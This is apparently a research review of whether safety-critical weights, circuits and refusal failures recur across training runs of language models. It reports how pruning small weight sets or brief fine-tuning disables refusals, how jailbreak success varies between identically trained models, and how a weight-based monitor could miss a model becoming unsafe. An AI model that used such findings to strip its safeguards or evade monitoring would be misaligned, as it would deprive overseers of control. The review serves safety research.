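A network that still performs well after pruning can mean different things, depending on how much training follows.

| Procedure | What good performance afterwards shows |
|---|---|
| Remove the part and test immediately | The trained network didn't need it on the inputs tested |
| Remove it, restore the other weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune again | The pretrained model can learn the task without it |
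| Train from the start in a way that prevents it from forming | The task doesn't require it |

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and removing one head lowers this to 20%. If developers retrain the model on data that includes refusals, it may recover to 95% using other heads. The head would look dispensable if tested after retraining, but it was critical to the model people were using.

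Fine-tuning can also cause damage that looks like pruning damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples without pruning them. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The models still produced an internal refusal signal, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the final layers. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

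If a model stops refusing after pruning and retraining, the retraining alone may be responsible. A study needs to retrain an unpruned copy on the same data for comparison. It also needs to measure refusals directly, because accuracy on ordinary tasks would barely reflect the change.

### Weights that matter for safety but not for average performance

The studies of ResNets and BERT measured only accuracy and similar scores. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used pruning to study safety in two chat versions of Llama 2. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and how much to ordinary tasks, then isolated the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Removing such weights, less than 3% of the total, made almost all the attacks they tried succeed,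 while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

Weights can therefore matter a great deal for safety without mattering much for average performance, which is direct evidence against using functional importance as a proxy for safety relevance. But the experiment excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, so it shows only that some safety-relevant weights are like this. Without that exclusion, removing the top-ranked weights for refusals reduced accuracy to about 35%, so some weights evidently matter for both refusals and ordinary tasks.

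Freezing the weights most important for safety did little to stop fine-tuning from making the model unsafe. With no weights frozen, fine-tuning on 50 ordinary examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to 91%. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety, it still reached 85%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, a monitor that checked only the original safety-critical weights could detect no change while the model became unsafe.

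A later paper, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), questions whether safety occupies a separate part of the network. For five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers took the difference between the weights before and after safety training and found the main directions of that change. If these directions were specific to safety, restricting later training to them should affect harmful behaviour much more than useful skills.

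When the researchers trained models on mathematics and kept only the part of the weight change along these directions, the models learned more than when they kept the same number of random directions. When they trained models on harmful answers, the same restriction also made the models more harmful. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change along these directions, which reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. They conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

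This contradicts the pruning result less directly than it seems to, because a few individual weights could be specific to safety even if the main directions of change, which combine very many weights, are not. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports this possibility. Orgad, Wei and colleagues made a model safer by pruning weights that help it produce harmful answers, whereas Wei and colleagues had pruned weights that help it refuse.

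Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass refusal. Ordinary abilities mostly survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing random weights of similar size had no such effect. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. The same method couldn't isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't find a separate set of weights for every target.

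The separation was clearer in models that had gone through alignment training. In a series of checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the separation first extended beyond refusal after the stage that trains the model to prefer some answers over others. The way developers train a model may therefore affect how separate its safety-relevant weights are, which could partly explain why studies disagree.

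Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary for harmful answers. Removing all the other weights destroys the model, so these weights aren't a complete mechanism for producing such answers. Fine-tuning the pruned model on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, which suggests that pruning hadn't removed the underlying knowledge.

### Do safety-critical weights recur?

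Nobody appears to have tested whether the safety-critical weights found by pruning recur across pretraining runs. Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 chat models, and Orgad and colleagues compared different models and stages of training but not different seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly notes that earlier researchers had compared the mechanism of refusal in general within one run or across different kinds of model, but "never across runs of one data recipe".

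The closest test is *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations changed most during safety training. In three models with about 7 billion parameters, they selected the top 20,000 neurons, around 3% to 6% of the total. Copying those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the version without safety training recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. When they repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds, starting from the same pretrained model, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

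That is far more stable than the BERT heads, but the training method probably explains much of it. Their fine-tuning could scale each neuron's activation but couldn't change what the neuron responds to or writes. Scaling also changes large activations more than small ones. A 20% increase adds 2 to an activation of 10 but only 0.02 to an activation of 0.1. Neurons with large activations could therefore reach the top of the list with every seed, whatever their role in safety. Fine-tuning all the weights might give a less stable list, and a different pretrained model would have different neurons altogether.

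The list of safety-critical parts found in a fixed model depends on how one looks for them. *NeST* (2026) describes a method that finds safety neurons by training a classifier on a model's activations. When only the classifier's seed changed, the average Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 76.8%. Changing the set of harmful prompts left an overlap of more than 90% for most models.

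Lists of individual weights seem to depend much more on the prompts. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) used ten datasets to find safety-critical weights, and the overlap between the resulting lists was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72 on the same measure. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.28 means 44% of the weights on one are also on the other. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of only about 0.005. But removing the weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, as Wei and colleagues did, can reduce the overlap. In one case with Llama 2, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18, so the weights most specific to safety may be the hardest to identify reliably.

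A proper test would compare several models with the same data, design and safety training but different pretraining seeds. Researchers would have to either match the neurons between runs first or compare more general properties, such as how many weights they need to remove to stop refusals and which layers those weights are in. If refusals in five runs all relied on a similarly small set of weights in similar layers, the vulnerability would be reproducible even if the individual weights differed.

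Such a test would also have to repeat the search with different prompts within each model. If the results from two prompt sets have an overlap of 0.28 on one model, the same overlap between two training runs would not be evidence that the seed changed anything.

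## Whether circuits recur when their components do not

Different heads, neurons and weights can carry out the same computation. Models from two training runs might both complete the sentence about Mary and John by finding the repeated name and copying the other one, but use different heads. A researcher who understood the computation could probably rebuild a monitor that relies on specific heads quickly after retraining.

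The evidence from small models mostly supports this view. But the tools for finding circuits are noisy enough to make two runs look different when they aren't.

### One algorithm, many frequencies

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. These networks are the clearest case because mathematicians can list all the matrices such a network could use. The simplest version of the task is adding numbers on a dial. On a dial numbered 0 to 4, 3 + 4 = 2, because the count returns to 0 after 4.

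By their account, the network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and scores each candidate answer c by how close the dial comes to its starting point when c is undone:

score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Here n is the number of positions and k is the frequency, which sets how many steps the dial turns for each unit. For 3 + 4 on the five-position dial, the scores are:

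| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2.00 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Either frequency alone gives the correct answer the highest score, and using both widens the gap between it and the other answers. For more complicated groups, other matrices replace the rotations, but the steps are the same.

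On a dial with 113 positions there are 56 different frequencies to choose from. Four transformers that differed only in their seed learned these:

- 16, 30 and 56
- 43, 49, 52 and 53
- 19, 25, 33 and 56
- 11, 12 and 18

Only frequency 56 appears twice. Random selection would produce about 1.3 shared frequencies in total across the six pairs of networks, so the frequencies look randomly chosen. This makes sense because 113 is prime, so renumbering the positions can turn any frequency into any other, and no frequency suits the task better than the rest.

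Matching neurons between these networks would miss the algorithm they share. The activations of a neuron devoted to frequency 16 are nearly uncorrelated with those of a neuron devoted to frequency 43, so neither neuron would seem to have a counterpart.

The learned frequencies are also critical within each run, even though the network could have used nearly any others. Removing the learned frequencies from the transformers raised the loss from almost zero to an average of 9.4 nats, compared with 4.7 for random guessing. Unstable attention heads may likewise be critical within a run even if their particular form is not.

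With other groups, the choice of which families of matrices to learn is less random. Across 50 seeds trained on the reorderings of five objects, some families appeared often and one never appeared. The family that formed most consistently early in training records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. In the main network, removing that family raised the loss to just 0.0009, while removing the other family it had learned raised the loss to 7.55. This is only one network, but it shows that a very reproducible feature can be minor.

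### Heads that change their function during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models. They followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was to complete the sentence about Mary and John, which the 160-million-parameter model does in three steps. Some heads detect which name has appeared twice. A second group passes this on to "name-mover" heads, which attend to the other name and copy it.

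Individual attention heads changed what they did during training. One began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as Friday after Thursday, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer became better at it. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues calculated a ratio for each step:

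share explained = effect of ablating the heads for this step / effect of ablating everything that could influence the next step

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They didn't shift sharply when heads changed function.

This test somewhat favours the conclusion. At every checkpoint, the researchers first selected heads that behaved as the known algorithm requires, then measured how much those heads explained. With 60% explained, another mechanism could grow or shrink unnoticed. Checkpoints of one run also share a history, while a new seed has to learn the circuit from scratch.

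The comparison across model sizes is closer to a test of separate runs, since each size started from its own random weights. The same three steps appeared in all the models that could do the task. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model didn't use a type of head that spots repeated words. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

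### A common layout in four small models

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of a 3-million-parameter model, using seeds that varied the starting weights and the order of the data. The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no feed-forward blocks.

The researchers estimated a susceptibility for each head and each token in its context. To do this, they made small random changes to the head's weights and checked whether the changes that harmed the model overall also made that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps predict the token. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, which they used to place 260,000 tokens on a map.

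The four maps looked very similar, with word endings, numbers and repeated sequences in much the same places, but the heads behind them differed. Two of the runs had two induction heads (the heads that continue a repeated sequence), and the other two had only one. Ablating a single induction head would probably do more damage in the runs with only one.

The similarity of the maps is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers judged the similarity mostly by eye, and in the run they studied most closely, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variance. That direction mainly reflects whether the heads in general raise or lower a token's probability, which may depend more on the text than on any circuit. The maps also differed between runs, with a group of tokens in long stretches of spaces splitting off from the rest during training in only two of them. A map of common kinds of token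 can't show whether a rare behaviour recurs.

### How one network yields hundreds of circuits

The studies above relied partly on knowing what the circuit should do. For an unfamiliar behaviour, researchers usually use an algorithm to find the circuit. The algorithm tests each edge, which is a connection that carries one component's output to another. It replaces the edge's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, for example with the names swapped, and records how much the model's output changes. It averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Testing every edge this way takes too long in large models, so most methods estimate the scores from gradients.

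Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much the circuit found depends on these choices in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used GPT-2 small and a task in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They varied the prompts, how the prompts were corrupted, the scoring method and other settings all at once, and collected 330 circuits from this one network.

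Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues write that seven edges appeared in more than 80%, but their list of frequencies shows only four above 80% and seven above 70%.

The circuits differ a lot, but far from randomly. If each had been 50 edges drawn by chance, the 330 circuits would have covered about 13,000 edges. The searches select edges from the same small region of the network but differ in which of those edges they include. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since changing the corruption changes what the search tests about the model.

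To isolate the effect of the data, Méloux and colleagues kept the settings fixed and repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the overlap measure also used for the lists of safety neurons. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, they have 25 distinct edges between them, so the index is 15/25, or 0.6, even though each circuit shares three quarters of its edges with the other.

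| Model | Task | Average Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Years | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Names | 0.39 | 66% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which only the first row reaches. They conclude that circuits are harder to identify reliably in larger models. That may be true, but in two of the three Llama cases the circuit's prediction differs from the model's on most prompts. If a search fails to find a working circuit, the instability of its results is weak evidence about the mechanism the model uses.

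Some circuits are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three searches for a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using different seeds and data subsets. The circuits found overlapped with Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0.

### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation comes from the prompts. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly, an edge's score typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The gradient estimates often varied by more than their average. An edge near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change, much as BERT's heads near the pruning cutoff did when the seed changed.

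*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced some of this noise to how a popular scoring method, EAP-IG, combines its gradients. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in small steps, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. Suppose an activation changes by 0 in the first of two steps and by 10 in the second, while the sensitivity is 5 and then 0.1. EAP-IG gives a score of 10 × 2.55 = 25.5, even though the output was barely sensitive to the activation when it changed. The paper's new method multiplies the change by the sensitivity at each step and adds the results, which gives 0 × 5 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.

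In GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits that the new method found from different prompt samples overlapped at least about as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more. So some of the variation that seemed to come from the network came from EAP-IG's calculations.

The choice of scoring method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while a single method's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A study that used one method on the first training run and another on the second would therefore find a large difference even if the networks were identical.

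Some variation between circuits comes from mixing templates, the different sentence patterns that express one task, and a better scoring method can't remove it. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, and these circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to different templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. The circuit for a mixed dataset is therefore a blend, and changing one template's share of the dataset from 70% to 30% could change the blend even if both underlying circuits were stable.

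Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. The average index was 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.56 for resampling. The two results may be compatible, because averaging over a dataset can hide differences between templates that are obvious in single prompts.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with a low Jaccard index share few edges, but they may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They built the sequences from common, intermediate or rare tokens and collected 75 circuits from five Pythia models, including those from three repeated searches for each condition in each model.

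Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, although the circuits looked specialized and those for rare tokens were larger. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between conditions. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of edges.

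A test may show no difference only because it is too weak to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the same tests detected that the circuits differed in function.

Circuits found on different templates seem to really differ. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one variant of a task reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs. Structural overlap is low whether or not the circuits really differ, so only the transfer test can distinguish the two cases.

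In that test, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. Doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the copying experiments, which could make a circuit seem to transfer when the connections the search selected do not.

### What stability filters keep and discard

Several methods try to make circuits more reproducible by repeating the search and keeping what recurs. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs 25 configurations and keeps only the edges that all of them select. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun a search on random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If each run deletes an example with probability p, their decision about that component is guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level,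 to survive r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5, so a guarantee against five changes requires runs that each use only about a tenth of the data. The resulting language circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy.

A simpler filter in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) keeps edges whose scores have a consistent sign over repeated resamples. Its confidence interval is the average score ± 1.96σ/√τ, where σ is the spread of the scores and τ is here the number of resamples. But σ already measures the uncertainty from the data, so dividing it by √τ means that more resampling alone shrinks the interval. For example, with an average of 0.02, a spread of 0.05 and 100 resamples, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03. The edge passes a threshold of zero, even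 though about a third of its scores would be negative if they were normally distributed.

Strict filters have the opposite problem when a network contains backup components. As with pruning in BERT, each search may keep only one of two heads that do the same job. If each head appears in half the searches, a filter that requires 95% agreement will drop both, although the network needs one of them. These filters also compare searches of only one network, so a circuit that passes may still be absent after the next training run.

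### Before calling a circuit specific to one run

Comparing circuits between training runs, like comparing sparse autoencoders or lists of safety-critical weights, first requires measuring how much the tool's results vary within each run. This can be done by repeating the search on resampled prompts, with the same method and the same mixture of templates for every network. For example, Tigges and colleagues saw the components of one circuit shift considerably even late in training, but the task had only 70 prompts and they report a single circuit per checkpoint, so some of that shift may have come from the search.

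The next step is to match components between networks and compare the overlap within each network with the overlap between networks. An average Jaccard index of 0.90 within each network and 0.30 between networks would be good evidence that the training seed matters, though imperfect matching also lowers the between-network index.

Even then, the circuits may differ only in their components, as with the dial frequencies. To find out, researchers have to compare the circuits' function by testing whether the same steps explain a similar share of the behaviour in both networks, and whether the two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. They should also show that their test can detect a known difference, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

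All the circuits here handle harmless tasks, such as choosing a name, a year or a verb. Two networks that use the same algorithm for these tasks could still differ in how they refuse a dangerous request.

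## Refusal behaviour in identically trained models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained a second time on the same data, and then given the same safety training, would fail on the same harmful requests. They found that it would fail about as often, but on partly different requests.

The researchers started from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text with its own filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three base models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different seed. They then gave all 75 base models the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice for each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced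 150 models.

Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 harmful requests, all worded to get around refusals. An automatic judge classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a request is the share of its 20 responses that were not refusals.

### Correcting for sampling noise

One response per prompt would have been too few, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Each model's decision to refuse, partly comply or fully comply changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts.

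Even 20 responses leave some noise. If a model's true failure rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1 across prompts. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used a standard correction:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation between two models' failure rates, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of rates. Each reliability was estimated by splitting the model's 20 responses into two halves of 10 and calculating the correlation h between the halves' failure rates. Rates based on 10 responses are noisier than rates based on 20, which lowers h, so the reliability was adjusted to ρ = 2h/(1 + h). For example, if h is 0.90 for both models, both reliabilities are 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.771 becomes 0.81.

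| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Failure rate of the second model on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest within a pretraining run, lower between seeds, and lowest between recipes. The least similar pair from a single pretraining run had a higher correlation (0.966) than the most similar pair from two runs of the same recipe (0.857).

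A straight-line prediction from one model's failure rates explains 97% of the variation in the other's when both models come from the same pretraining run, 66% when they come from two runs of the same recipe, and 61% when their recipes differ. These percentages are the squared correlations between the models' failure rates.

In the last column of the table, the prompts that worked best against one model worked 93% as often against another run of the same recipe, so most of what a tester learns about one model's worst failures also applies to the other. But some of this agreement arises only because certain prompts are hard for every model. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate the general strength of each attack and the general difficulty of refusing each request. After they subtracted both, the correlation between two runs of one recipe fell to about 0.42, while models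 from the same run still agreed closely.

Comparisons between attacks are less dependable. The same attack worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of one recipe. Near-ties could explain some of this, since the best of the 91 attacks may have led by very little. But even when one attack led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons between runs and 2.2% of comparisons within a run. An evaluation of one checkpoint therefore only partly describes other runs of the same recipe.

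### Where models fail and how often

Chang and colleagues also compared the models' average failure rates. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these rates between models, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The recipe therefore seems to matter much more for how often a model fails than for where it fails.

Both results can hold because a correlation ignores differences in the average. Suppose three models have these failure rates on four prompts:

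| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Model B | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Model C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% |

Models A and B have a correlation of 1, although B fails far more often. Models A and C fail equally often, but their correlation is −1. A data recipe could make a model more or less likely to refuse in general, as with A and B, while chance in pretraining changes which prompts it fails to refuse.

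Averaging can also hide large differences between runs on single prompts. With a correlation of 0.811, the part of a model's failure rate on a prompt that another run can't predict has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If these deviations were independent across prompts, they would shift an average over 3,212 prompts by only about 0.4 points.

The three variance shares are very uncertain, however. The 95% interval runs from 12% to 70% for the recipe's share and from 16% to 59% for the base model's. Under a second automatic judge the order reversed, and the base model's share was 49% and the recipe's 23%. The finding about where models fail is much stronger, because it held under both judges.

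### Repeating a run from its own seed

Training again with the same seed did not fully reproduce the same failures. Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. The average correlation across the three runs was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of this recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a run.

The runs differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the order matter. For example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice, rounding to three significant digits each time, gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. In the training runs, such differences appeared in the weights after the first step and grew. By the end, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different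 seed.

The researchers also trained one model that shared only its starting weights with an existing run, and another that shared only its data order. Neither similarity made the failures more alike. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

The small advantage of a shared seed may be due to chance. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851). The comparison also involves very few base models, and its confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Either way, reusing the seed doesn't preserve a model's particular weaknesses, so a developer who wants to reproduce the same failures has to keep the trained weights.

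### Checking the judge and the model size

The automatic judge often labelled refusals as compliance. An audit against human labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. If the judge made the same errors on very similar responses, it could make models from one run look more alike than they are.

To test whether the judge had created the difference, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, compared with 0.203 higher by the judge's labels on the same responses. So the judge didn't create the difference, though it may have exaggerated it. The human estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, and it doesn't correct for sampling noise.

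The difference also appeared in smaller models trained on the main recipe. It was 0.204 with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with 1 billion. Replacing the safety examples in the post-training data with other public ones barely changed the difference, which was 0.178 compared with 0.175.

### Variation from later training

Chance in fine-tuning can also change how often a model fulfils unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions, using five seeds for each combination. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

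Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. The range was widest for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that 9-point range is probably sampling noise, because with one response per request, the highest and lowest scores of five identical models would differ by up to 4.6 percentage points on average. The range is also the largest from many settings, so it overstates the typical effect of a seed.

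Fraser and colleagues measured only overall harmfulness, so their result doesn't show whether the five copies failed on the same requests. The correlation of 0.984 within a pretraining run suggests that they might have, but Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples. Fine-tuning on different data could change the pattern much more.

Two models can also look equally safe and then respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly trained model into branches whose training differed only in the last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the training up to that point. After identical fine-tuning, the branches were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

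The researchers then gave every branch the same further training on which answers to prefer. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had ended on safety-related text. This difference came from a deliberate change of data rather than chance, but it still means that equal refusal rates at one stage don't guarantee equal rates after the next.

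### What differs inside the models

Chang and colleagues mainly compared the models' behaviour, which doesn't show which parts of the network cause the differences. But they also examined each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones.

The refusal directions of two models post-trained from the same pretraining run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. For models from different runs, the average was −0.021, which is practically no similarity. Each run has its own internal coordinates, so this doesn't show that the runs refuse in different ways.

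The researchers fitted a rotation between two runs' activations and applied it to the first run's refusal direction. In the second run, the rotated direction had on average 90% as much effect on refusal as that run's own direction. Without the rotation, the first run's direction had almost no effect. This fits the proposal in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separate runs learn the same features up to a rotation. However, the best-aligned directions didn't always have the largest effect, so the rotated direction may not be the one the second model normally uses.

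Another experiment tested whether differences along this direction cause the different failures. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a model's activations lay along its refusal direction in a late layer, then changed only that value to match another run's, after putting both on a common scale. The edit closed about 49% of the gap between the usual agreement in failures across runs and the agreement within a run. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models agree less than before the edit.

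About half of the difference therefore seems to pass through a single number per prompt, at least in the three base models of the one recipe tested. Many heads and neurons could contribute to that number, and the experiment didn't identify which ones do or explain the other half of the difference. The results are direct evidence that a safety behaviour varies between runs, but they can't show that the least reproducible components are responsible.

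### Why unusual requests may vary more

Responses to harmless prompts also varied between runs. In the main recipe, the correlation between runs was 0.890 for plainly worded harmful requests, 0.851 for harmless prompts and 0.814 for requests worded to get around refusals. Behaviour was therefore more reproducible on plainly worded harmful requests than on harmless prompts, so safety behaviour as a whole wasn't the least reproducible kind.

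Ordinary abilities vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, and finds that accuracy on common benchmarks varies greatly with the seed. To show that refusal is unusually variable, a study would have to compare it with ordinary question answering item by item, using the same models and noise correction.

Runs may disagree more on unusual inputs simply because training contains fewer examples of them. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token predictions across five seeds of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' predictions p and q:

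KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token)/q(token)]

The divergence is zero when two runs give every token the same probability. If only two tokens are possible, and one run gives them 70% and 30% while the other gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence is 0.34 nats.

Predictions agreed less across seeds for rare tokens than for common ones, and less for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as "the". On rare tokens, trained models disagreed more than untrained ones. Untrained models agree with each other because they all give every token about the same probability.

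This makes it plausible that responses to rare harmful requests also vary more between runs. But the test measured rare tokens, not rare behaviours. It used only 4,662 tokens of ordinary text, and none of the models had learned to refuse. Post-training may also include thousands of refusals, so rarity in pretraining may matter less for refusal than for vocabulary.

### From 1 billion parameters to frontier models

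Differences this large may or may not persist in frontier models. Results for three model sizes don't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale. The gap in refusals was smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million, but when the judge instead assessed whether responses were harmful, the gap grew from 0.064 to 0.165. The sizes are also hard to compare because the smallest models failed on most prompts, which left less room for differences between them.

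Some evidence suggests that larger models should agree more. Fehlauer and colleagues found that, late in training, larger models' predictions converged faster across seeds, while the smallest models never settled on a shared solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But these two studies compare different models on ordinary questions, not repeated training runs of one model, and refusal could follow another pattern.

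There is also some evidence that chance still matters in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed between fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model moved accuracy by roughly twice the usual margin of error for a benchmark of the size used. Because this result is about accuracy and the fine-tuning seed, it provides little evidence about whether a model from a second pretraining run would refuse the same requests.

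Frontier models also get more extensive safety training than the models in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which had no reinforcement learning stage. More training could push different runs towards the same refusals, but it could also remove the failures they share and leave mostly those specific to each run. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 50 of these failures are shared. The models behave alike on 99% of the prompts, yet a complete list of one model's failures would contain only half of the other's.

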